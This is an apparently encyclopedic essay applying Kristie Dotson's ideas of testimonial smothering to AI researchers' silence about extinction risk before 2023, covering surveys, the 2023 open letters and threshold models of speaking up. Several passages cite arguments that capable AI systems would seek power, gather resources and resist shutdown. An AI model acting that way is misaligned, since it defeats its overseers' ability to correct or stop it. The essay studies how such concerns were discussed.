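# Testimonial Smothering and Self-Silencing about AI Risk

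## What are testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering?

Testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering are two ways in which an audience can stop a speaker from passing on what she knows. Both terms come from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. The philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011) used them in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* to describe how members of oppressed groups lose the chance to give testimony. Testimony here means telling others something so that they may come to believe it on the speaker's word. An audience quiets a speaker when it fails to recognise her as someone who knows. In smothering, the speaker sees that her audience seems unable to take in her testimony properly, so she cuts it before anyone hears it.

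In an invented case, a researcher who trains language models is writing a talk for a machine-learning conference. Her draft ends by saying that she puts the chance of human extinction from the successors of these systems at about one in ten. She believes this and could defend it at length if asked. The evening before the talk, she deletes the sentence, though nobody has told her to. The next day she presents her results and takes some friendly questions about the error bars.

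The story alone does not settle whether the researcher smothered her testimony in Dotson's sense. Self-silencing means withholding or softening a view one holds, for any reason. Smothering is narrower, and whoever applies the word is claiming that the audience failed the speaker. People also hold things back for ordinary reasons; Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, mentions sparing someone offence and ending an overlong conversation. Perhaps the researcher thought that the sentence would distract from her technical result, in which case her silence was strategic reticence, a means to a further aim.

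Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person gives to such a catastrophe. The invented researcher's p(doom) is at least 10 per cent, since extinction is only one of the outcomes that count. The number is imprecise because people differ over what they include in "doom" and by what date. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models.

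### Credibility and prejudice

Dotson developed her account partly as a criticism of Miranda Fricker's. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, begins with the fact that listeners must judge how far to trust a speaker, usually on the spot and with the help of stereotypes. A speaker who receives less credibility than she deserves has a "credibility deficit", and if prejudice causes the deficit, she suffers a testimonial injustice. In Fricker's central case, the cause is identity prejudice, which is prejudice based on the speaker's race, sex, class or another feature of her social identity.

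Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, stands trial for the rape of a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely disbelieve him. They listen to him, but their beliefs about Black men prevent them from perceiving him as telling the truth.

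Many credibility deficits are not injustices on this account. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a stranger online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so discounts what he says about moral philosophy, though the stranger is an ethicist too. Her mistake is unlucky but does not wrong him. Fricker thinks this holds even if the search was very careless, because a stupid error does not insult him as a knower. A credibility deficit is an injustice only if there is something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, and Fricker proposes that this is prejudice.

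Some of Fricker's smaller examples resemble the AI researcher's situation more closely than Tom Robinson's case does. In one, the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and give authors who use it less credit than they deserve. In another, working scientists at a conference disdain the philosophers of science attending it as out of touch with real scientific practice. Fricker counts both as testimonial injustices but calls them incidental, because the victims don't face the prejudice in the rest of their lives. The injustice to Tom Robinson is systematic because he faces racism in every part of his life. Fricker thinks incidental injustices can still be serious, since repeated dismissals in one area can ruin a person's life if they undermine the project that makes it worth living.

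Much then depends on whether a low opinion is a prejudice or a conclusion. A referee who has studied a method and found it worthless is doing his job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells a case that Fricker takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. A boy named Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are bad at abstract thought. He meets no evidence against the belief, so he is wrong without being irrational. If he kept the belief after studying at university beside very capable women, he would be irrational and prejudiced. Colleagues who wince at the word "extinction" may have weighed the arguments and rejected them, or may never have heard them, and the speaker cannot always tell which.

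Fricker also describes people whom nobody asks for their testimony. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she discusses the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager stabbed by a white gang in Greenwich, London, in April 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who was with him, was the chief witness. The police apparently assumed that there had been a fight, treated Brooks as part of the trouble, and asked him little. The only senior officer present before the ambulance arrived did not try to find out from him what had happened. Fricker describes Brooks as "pre-emptively silenced". When he did get to speak, the officers took his distress for hostility, which she treats as a separate way of blocking the same knowledge. Pre-emptive silencing resembles smothering in that no testimony reaches the hearer. But the conference researcher had the chance to speak throughout her talk, and Brooks never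 properly did.

### What a speaker needs from her hearers

In Fricker's cases, hearers believe the speaker too little, but Dotson is interested in a failure that can occur before the question of belief arises. She builds on reciprocity, a condition the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby set out in 1995. As Joly Chock and Matheson report it in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, a linguistic exchange succeeds only if the audience understands both the speaker's words and what she is doing with them. Suppose the researcher had kept her sentence and the hall had laughed, taking it for gallows humour. The audience would have understood her words but not that she was giving an estimate.

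She would have lacked uptake, a term that Mohamed (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Testimonial Smothering*, takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A hearer gives uptake by recognising the content of the testimony, and the speech act, as the speaker intended them. Uptake doesn't require agreement, so a colleague who replies that he knows the arguments and that his own estimate is one in ten thousand has given the researcher full uptake.

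A speaker depends on her hearers for uptake. Dotson calls one kind of failure to provide it epistemic violence. In the definition that Joly Chock and Matheson quote, this is a refusal, intentional or not, "to communicatively reciprocate a linguistic exchange owing to pernicious ignorance". Pernicious ignorance is reliable ignorance that, in a given context, harms someone. "Reliable" here means predictable, in that the gap in the hearer's knowledge is of a kind that will repeatedly produce the same failure.

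Reliable ignorance is often harmless. Dotson's example, in a passage that New Discourses' *Epistemic Violence* reprints in order to attack it, is a three-year-old who predictably knows nothing about voting in Michigan, which usually harms nobody. Whether ignorance is pernicious depends on the situation, including who holds power over whom, and on whether the ignorance contributes to a harmful practice such as silencing. It can be pernicious whether or not the hearer intends harm or is to blame, and Dotson says outright that children can commit epistemic violence.

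This departs from Fricker, although the two would often agree about cases. Neither would count the ethicist's misreading of the staff page as an injustice. Fricker would not because the ethicist did nothing ethically bad, and Dotson would not because a one-off mix-up about a listing is not a predictable gap in what she knows. But if a blameless hearer failed in the same way every time and this harmed someone, Dotson would have grounds for calling it an injustice and Fricker would not.

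New Discourses, a website hostile to this whole school of philosophy, objects that the word "violence" exaggerates, and that a charge which doesn't require intent depends heavily on the accuser's interpretation. The first objection seems fair, but the definition can be kept without the word. The second is stronger. Dotson herself says that identifying pernicious ignorance depends on context and on a reading of power relations, and people who already disagree about a subject will read those differently. Someone who thinks the fear of AI catastrophe is unfounded is unlikely to accept that their failure to understand it is a harmful gap in their knowledge.

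### Quieting, and the conditions of smothering

Testimonial quieting happens when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower. She may say everything she meant to say, but, in a phrase of Dotson's that Warman quotes, a speaker "needs an audience to identify, or at least recognize, her as a knower". Stereotypes are a main cause. Warman gives the example of a stereotype that makes women less likely to be believed on matters thought to require rigour and a cool head. If the researcher had read out her sentence, and the audience had dismissed her as a crank and discounted the rest of her talk as well, that would at least look like quieting.

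Smothering is something the speaker does to her own words. Dotson defines it as "the truncating of one's own testimony" so that what remains is only content for which the audience has shown itself competent. She gives three circumstances that mark such cases, which Warman and Joly Chock and Matheson both reproduce:

1. The content of the testimony is unsafe and risky.
2. The audience has demonstrated to the speaker that it is testimonially incompetent with respect to that content.
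3. The incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance.

Commentators disagree about whether smothering requires all of these circumstances. Warman says that it "typically" occurs in them, and notes a doubt in the literature about whether they are necessary. Mohamed holds that at least the risk and the demonstrated incompetence must be present.

Testimony is unsafe if an audience "can easily fail to find [it] fully intelligible". It is also risky if that failure could produce false beliefs that do social, political or material harm. Testimony can be unsafe without being risky. For example, a lecture on the mathematics of knots is unsafe before almost any audience, but a false belief about knots rarely hurts anyone.

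Dotson's example of testimony that is both unsafe and risky comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote in 1991 about silence over domestic violence in Black communities. When a Black woman in the United States speaks of violence at home, she is reporting what one man did. Hearers who already hold a stereotype of the violent Black man may take her report as confirming it. Warman explains that they mistake an account of a particular wrong for evidence of a general trend, and so miss what she was telling them. The beliefs they form then harm Black people at large. Crenshaw argued that people of colour have to weigh that harm against the need to face the problem, and Dotson adds that silence often harms those who suffer the violence.

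A hearer has testimonial competence if she appears able to understand a piece of testimony and to notice where she has not understood it. The second ability matters as much as the first. Dotson illustrates this with a layperson at a theoretical physics lecture who follows some of it, gets lost, and knows that she is lost. She is a competent hearer even though she could not solve the equations on the board. Competence therefore does not require expertise, and a minister or journalist with no training in machine learning can be a competent audience for a worry about AI. A professor of machine learning can be an incompetent audience if he is sure he has understood a claim that he has mistaken for another.

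Joly Chock and Matheson point out that the speaker's assessment depends on whether the audience *seems* able to understand, so a speaker may misjudge an audience that would have understood. But the hearers must have done something to show incompetence. Warman thinks this requirement is too demanding, and reads it as a guard against one kind of counterexample, in which a speaker keeps quiet because of unreasonable doubts about hearers who have done nothing to earn them.

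Dotson illustrates how a question can show pernicious ignorance with an encounter that the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin described in her 1996 article "Conversations I Can't Have". Harvin is working in a public library when a white woman asks what she is researching. Harvin answers that she is researching raising Black sons in this society. The woman promptly asks how that is any different from raising white sons, and her tone suggests to Harvin that she thinks Harvin is making something out of nothing. Harvin politely pretends to be running out of time and leaves.

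The woman does not know that there is a difference, and her tone suggests that, unlike the layperson at the physics lecture, she does not recognize her own ignorance. Dotson calls this kind of ignorance situated because it follows from a person's social position. Mohamed observes that the woman has probably never had to raise a Black child in the United States, so she has had no occasion to learn what it involves or to notice the gap in her knowledge. For Mohamed, the harm lies partly in the doubt that the question casts on Harvin as someone with knowledge to offer, and partly in the silence itself.

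Harvin's reply contained nothing about her subject. Mohamed finds the same pattern in all of Dotson's examples, where the speaker leaves out everything relevant. But Mohamed argues that the definition also covers a speaker who leaves out only what her listeners cannot handle and keeps talking about the topic. If Mohamed is right, the term "testimonial smothering" can still apply to the invented researcher even though she gave the rest of her talk. Dotson's wording seems to support this, since truncating something leaves part of it in place.

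### Why Dotson calls the silence coerced

Harvin chose to leave, and the researcher pressed the delete key herself. Dotson's account still treats this kind of silence as coerced, even without a threat, because a speaker depends on her hearers. Harvin would have wanted to give an answer about her research that her questioner could understand, but she couldn't, and only the questioner could have changed that. She could either speak and be misunderstood or cut what she would have said. Dotson describes the result as pressure to which the speaker "capitulates".

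Fricker's account of power helps explain how such pressure works when nobody visibly applies it. A traffic warden has power over a driver when she fines him, but also, passively, when he parks carefully because she could. Power based on social identity can work passively too. Fricker imagines a society in which women are never supposed to contradict men. A man there does not have to do anything to silence a woman, because she is already silent.

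Still, this is a broad sense of "coerced", and without the three conditions it would include ordinary choices, such as a lecturer's decision to cut material the audience will not follow. Mohamed distinguishes smothering from avoiding a topic to prevent a quarrel, because in smothering the hearers have signalled their incompetence and so harmed the speaker as a knower. Dotson writes only that when a speaker gives in to pressure not to introduce unsafe and risky testimony, it is *possible* that smothering or some other coerced silencing has taken place.

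Warman describes smothering as the result of anticipated quieting. The speaker expects her testimony to fail, so she withholds it. This fits Harvin well, since she had just watched a stranger dismiss her subject, but it fits Crenshaw's case less well. The woman who keeps quiet about violence at home may expect hearers to believe everything she says about her husband, but she fears what they will then conclude about other men. On the evening before her talk, the AI researcher could have feared that the audience would dismiss her, or that someone in it would believe her and report a rough personal estimate the next morning as a scientific finding.

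## What did AI researchers keep quiet about before 2023?

Before 2023, AI researchers rarely discussed human extinction in their technical work. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length whether AI could pose a risk of human extinction. Some researchers who didn't discuss the subject may have been hiding a worry, while others weren't worried or had never considered the question. There is a fair amount of first-hand evidence about how the field responded to people who raised the subject, but much less about who kept quiet and why.

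### How human-level AI became a disreputable subject

AI researchers were once open about wanting to build machines as intelligent as people. In 1955 the field's founders conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed, as the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They also describe a poll from around 1972, in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists about, among other things, the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

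Earlier researchers had promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it. Müller and Bostrom call 1972 and 1973 turning years, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* and the mathematician James Lighthill delivered an influential critical report on AI research in Britain. The field has since gone through several cycles of excitement and stagnation, and researchers call a period of reduced funding and interest an "AI winter". Critch and Krueger cite a forecast from as late as 2008 that another winter would arrive in the 2010s. It never came, but people who began their careers around then had reason to fear it. Because of the earlier failures, anyone who talked about human-level AI could seem about to repeat the same mistake.

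When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they described general AI as merely a distant guiding idea for most of the field, which worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. They wrote that the notion of human-level intelligence "generates resistance". In their questionnaire they avoided "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence", because they thought such terms would associate it with certain groups or opinions, and used a newly coined term, "high-level machine intelligence", instead. This is modest but first-hand evidence of a stigma, since they wanted answers from the field and judged that they would get fewer if they used the ordinary vocabulary.

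Critch and Krueger note that the idea of extinction through AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that press reports drew heavily on the fiction, which deterred some academics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) calls the result "Terminator-aversion". He thinks it likely that many researchers, having seen sensational coverage, equate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood films, but he offers this as a conjecture, without measurements.

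David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Andrew Critch, later described the same history from his own experience in an April 2023 *New Scientist* essay, titled *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* online and *Facing AI extinction* in print. Before the deep-learning revolution of 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several hype cycles had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction, although in Krueger's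 experience the researchers often did not know the arguments.

Krueger is a single witness who is arguing for a conclusion, and ARCHES does not count as independent support because he co-wrote it. But he describes colleagues who did not know the arguments and did not notice that they didn't know them, the kind of gap that makes an audience incompetent in Dotson's sense. He reports deferring to his colleagues, taking their calm as evidence that they had thought the matter through, but does not write that he hid a worry of his own.

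### Dismissals, and attempts at respectability

Researchers who spoke publicly about the risk were often dismissive. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. In the passages Yampolskiy quotes, the panel reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It also suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panelists had reviewed at least some of the earlier writing, so it would be unfair to call their view mere prejudice. Still, it would have shown a worried young researcher that senior colleagues did not share the concern.

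The best-known dismissal, usually credited to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, compares worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while scientists already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. The reply shows that the analogy is weak, but Ng also held that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be worth much attention now, and that researchers should put better-defined problems first.

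Other critics used ruder words for the worry or for the people who had it. Yampolskiy's list includes "pseudoscientific", "paranoid", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". Researchers therefore had reason to expect ridicule, but the list mixes remarks from computer scientists, psychologists and web developers, so it doesn't show how common such language was among AI researchers.

There were serious efforts to make the subject respectable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry a book-length academic treatment, and tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The same year Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in publicly warning that success in creating AI might be the last event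 in human history. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence. An open letter from that time called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent researchers signed it, which they could do without saying that AI might kill everyone.

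Technical work typically raised the subject in mild wording like this. Critch and Krueger observe that most research relevant to extinction also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, so authors tend to explain it in terms of those problems. A researcher studying how to make a system reliably accept shutdown can write about household robots, for example. Whether this counts as self-silencing depends on her reason. If she chose the robots to make the problem concrete, she withheld nothing that mattered to her paper, but if she chose them because reviewers would have laughed at talk of extinction, she left out some of what she would have said to suit her audience. Critch and Krueger give concreteness as the reason, and they welcome the overlap with smaller problems.

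In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell writes that "a kind of denialism is emerging" within the AI community, and that some of his colleagues had even denied that the field could ever reach its long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver who is heading for a cliff with all of humanity aboard and tells the passengers not to worry, because the bus will run out of fuel first. Russell also writes that when a technical audience first hears about the risk, some people deny that there is a problem and some propose an instant solution. Others accept that the risk is real but deflect it, for example by saying of the problems that "it's best not to mention them at all".

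### The advice to keep quiet

Yampolskiy records this last attitude as a separate argument called "Keep it Quiet". Its proponents, whom he doesn't name, hold that public discussion of AI risk could endanger research funding, invite government regulation and bring on another AI winter. Some also fear for the field's reputation. Yampolskiy is not a neutral reporter, since he files the argument among "biased objections" in a paper whose stated aim includes reducing scepticism. He gives one concrete incident, in which a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI and senior researchers then contacted its authors with concerns about how such publications could affect the development and funding of AI research. He also lists, for later study, the fear that important AI researchers would become angry and retaliate.

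A person who follows this advice is practising strategic reticence. She may say nothing to funders and regulators precisely because she expects them to understand her. With fear of retaliation, the pressure comes instead from colleagues with power over the speaker's career. Either motive can keep someone silent even when the audience would understand the testimony.

Critch and Krueger give a more general account in ARCHES. They treat "discourse impairment" as a hazard in itself, in which trouble communicating about extinction risk keeps people and institutions from assessing and addressing it together. They describe four ways this could happen.

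- Alarmism: people raise too many concerns that turn out to be unreasonable, and listeners come to see the whole subject as inflammatory, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.
- Politicization: positions on the risk become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change have.
- Information security: researchers come to regard what they know as too dangerous to share widely, and collaboration on safety suffers.
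- Association with science fiction: planning for safer AI reminds people of exciting stories, and they take it less seriously than they should.

The four do not all lead to the same kind of silence. A researcher who withholds a dangerous detail for security reasons fears that someone will understand and use it, while one who fears sounding like a film trailer expects people to misunderstand. The closest parallel to the invented conference speaker appears under politicization, where Critch and Krueger cite 2013 work by Brysse and colleagues arguing that climate scientists may systematically underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Those scientists kept publishing on the subject and, on this account, softened only their estimates.

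This part of ARCHES is mostly about what could happen rather than what had happened by 2020. But it also calls for attention to whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views on AI's impacts to one another and to the public, so the answer was presumably unclear at the time. ARCHES has no measurements of this, and suggests that social scientists might do useful work on it.

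### What researchers answered in confidence

Surveys can help compare what researchers said publicly with what they thought privately. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in four groups, and 170 responded. One group was the hundred most-cited living AI authors they could identify, of whom 29 answered. On average, these 29 gave an 8 per cent probability that high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24 per cent. The senior technical researchers were thus less worried than the conference attendees, but on average they did not dismiss the risk.

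Two larger surveys followed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first in 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The research organisation AI Impacts repeated most of the questions between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Fuller results are in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

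| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | About 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%), some of them partial |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Called Russell's problem at least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
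| Called it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI | 63% | 40% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% |

The questionnaire quoted "Russell's problem", the argument that a capable machine pursues the objective people gave it and will tend to protect itself and gather resources to achieve it. That objective may not match human values, in which case people get a result they asked for but did not want.

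The surveys have some protection against the obvious biases. The 2016 questionnaire, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, opens with a promise of confidentiality, and Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitation so that worried researchers would not be especially likely to accept. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents, who had on average spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations. Grace and colleagues consider these differences small, but they mean that the senior people who shape a field's norms were somewhat less likely to answer.

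The 5 per cent figure is a probability that assumes human-level machines will arrive, without saying when, and respondents were deeply divided. In 2022, 48 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while 25 per cent gave it no chance. Answers to similar questions also varied. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen, and the median was 10 per cent. A similar question in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had produced a median of 2 per cent.

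Some critics who publicly dismissed the singularity on behalf of the whole field claimed more agreement than researchers' confidential survey answers showed. Two academics, Dubhashi and Lappin, wrote that its probability seemed "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed. In a 2016 survey, respondents considered an argument that once AI did nearly all research, it would soon speed up technological progress more than tenfold. Only 26 per cent of them put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 20 per cent or less. The comparison is inexact because the survey question set no date for AI taking over research.

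### Did researchers misjudge one another?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. The usual example is a lecture that none of the students understood. When the lecturer invites questions, nobody raises a hand. Each student knows that she is keeping quiet from embarrassment, but assumes the others are quiet because they understood. They would discover their mistake only if someone spoke up.

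This diagnosis fits AI research before 2023 only if researchers' public statements differed from their private opinions and they misjudged what their colleagues thought. The surveys show that many researchers thought catastrophe possible, and if few of them said so, each could have concluded that she was alone. But the evidence on whether they misjudged their colleagues' views is poor.

AI Impacts came closest to measuring pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers in 2016, when it asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would exist. More than half chose "not much", although the forecasts varied enormously. So these respondents thought their views were more typical than they were, whereas people in pluralistic ignorance wrongly think their views are unusual. The question also covered only dates, so a researcher could have thought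 her forecast was typical while believing she was alone in fearing extinction.

Krueger's story does not fit the pattern well either. As a newcomer, he took his colleagues' calm as a sign that they had good reasons for it, much as the student interprets the silence of the hall. But he later concluded that many of them had never examined the arguments, not that they had secretly shared his concern. The pattern is also harder to apply to the years after Puerto Rico. AI Impacts remarked in 2016 that people had recently begun to see AI risk as a mainstream concern among researchers, and that it was hard to tell whether those speaking up were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". If that perception was widespread in the field, a worried researcher had less reason to think she was alone. Pluralistic ignorance remains possible, especially in particular labs and departments, but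 these surveys do not establish it.

### The case that the question was premature

Many researchers may have kept quiet simply because they thought it was too early to say anything useful, or because they had not thought about AI risk at all. The computer scientist Michael Littman defended the first position in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He did not object to raising awareness, but he thought that proposing specific safety mechanisms for an AI nobody yet understood was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of the car. A researcher who held this view could accept that advanced AI might be dangerous and still have nothing to contribute.

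The 2016 survey supports this explanation fairly well. Seventy per cent of respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, yet 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, so many people must have given both answers. A third had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level machines would arrive. The questionnaire asked for "current best guesses", and a number given in a twelve-minute survey may not be an opinion that the respondent had been holding back. AI Impacts itself acknowledged that the 5 per cent could be a misuse of small probabilities.

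Long timelines made silence even more natural. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41 per cent of those who voted expected machines to need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent answered "never". Computer scientists also rarely wrote about the harms of their work in general, as Critch and Krueger point out, so researchers who left extinction out of a paper on image recognition probably left out surveillance too.

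Much of the silence can be explained without suppression, because a researcher who has never considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe has no testimony on the subject to smother. Krueger's view is roughly that stigma produced this lack of thought, since students learned early that serious people did not ask such questions. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because a survey cannot easily distinguish people who avoided a question because it was disreputable from those who found it uninteresting.

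A belief that the question was premature does not explain the hostility, however. Someone who thinks a problem is being raised fifty years too early has no need to call the people raising it paranoid, and the senior researchers who complained about the paper on malevolent AI were concerned about its effects on funding. Each explanation is probably true of some people, but the proportions are unknown. The stronger claim lacks testimony from researchers who were worried at the time and hid it. Russell spoke openly, Yampolskiy published on AI risk for years, and Krueger describes deferring to his colleagues.

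Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, but the share of respondents who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems fell from 63 to 40 per cent. The two samples were largely different people, so some of the change may reflect who answered. If the change was real, fewer researchers thought the problem could wait, though they had not become much more pessimistic about the outcome. By the summer of 2022, 58 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. The belief that it was too early to work on the problem was therefore a weaker reason for silence just before the public statements of 2023 than it had been in 2016.

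## Why did many of them speak up in 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed public warnings about advanced AI, and two of the most honoured people in the field explained why they now feared where their own work was leading. They may have changed their minds after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, both of which surprised many experts. Or they may have been worried for years and spoken only when they saw others doing so. The difference matters for any claim that they smothered their testimony, because someone who began to worry in February 2023 was not hiding that worry the year before.

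### From the pause letter to Bengio's essay

In an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute listed several fears, from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", so people with different worries could sign. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and the Institute's page later showed more than 31,000.

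Geoffrey Hinton did not sign it. He worked part-time at Google and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In March, CBS News asked him how likely it was that AI could wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," he replied, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On 1 May he confirmed that he had left Google. CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and denied that he had left to criticise the company. Two days later he told a technology conference that he was "sounding the alarm", according to MIT Sloan.

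On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the Center explained why it was asking people to sign. Experts and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and the Center wanted to overcome this obstacle. It also wanted to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took such risks seriously.

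Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed the statement. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not LeCun. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose he kept the text short to unite people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. TRPlane reported that Hendrycks credited the idea of a one-sentence statement to David Krueger, who had criticised his colleagues' dismissiveness in *New Scientist* the month before.

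Bengio had signed the pause letter too. He later wrote about his reasons, and began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by admitting that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". On 12 August he published a more personal essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), in which he objected to a BBC headline that had him feeling "lost" over his life's work. He explained that he was changing his mind about whether his research was good for humanity, and that this was hard because he had built his career and identity on the belief that it was.

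### How a list of names can end a silence

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. By the end of 2022, a worried researcher could have looked up the AI Impacts survey and found that other researchers shared her worry. But she would not have known which of her colleagues had answered it or whether they had read the results. After 30 May 2023, she could see Hinton's name in the newspaper and assume that her colleagues had seen it too and expected her to have seen it. She could then bring up extinction at lunch without first having to show that serious people discuss it. A news story doesn't create the endless levels of knowledge that the strict definition requires, but a few levels are probably enough for her to raise the subject.

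A list of signatures can make it common knowledge only that the signatories say they are concerned. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, claimed more when he told ABC News that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that "the threats from AI are real". The list is at best indirect evidence that the threats are real.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such a list could change what people do. He considers choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make them, such as joining a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for her. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, since they have more to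 lose if few others join.

Suppose ten researchers are privately worried about AI. One will speak even if nobody else does, one will speak after one other person has, one after two others have, and so on up to a researcher who will speak only after the other nine. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks, so the one with threshold 1 does too. Two people have now spoken, so the one with threshold 2 joins them, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

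If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, perhaps after moving to a more nervous employer, the number of speakers would fall from ten to one. The researcher with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak first. No private belief would have changed, and the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

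| People who have spoken so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People willing to speak, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 10 |
| People willing to speak, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 10 |

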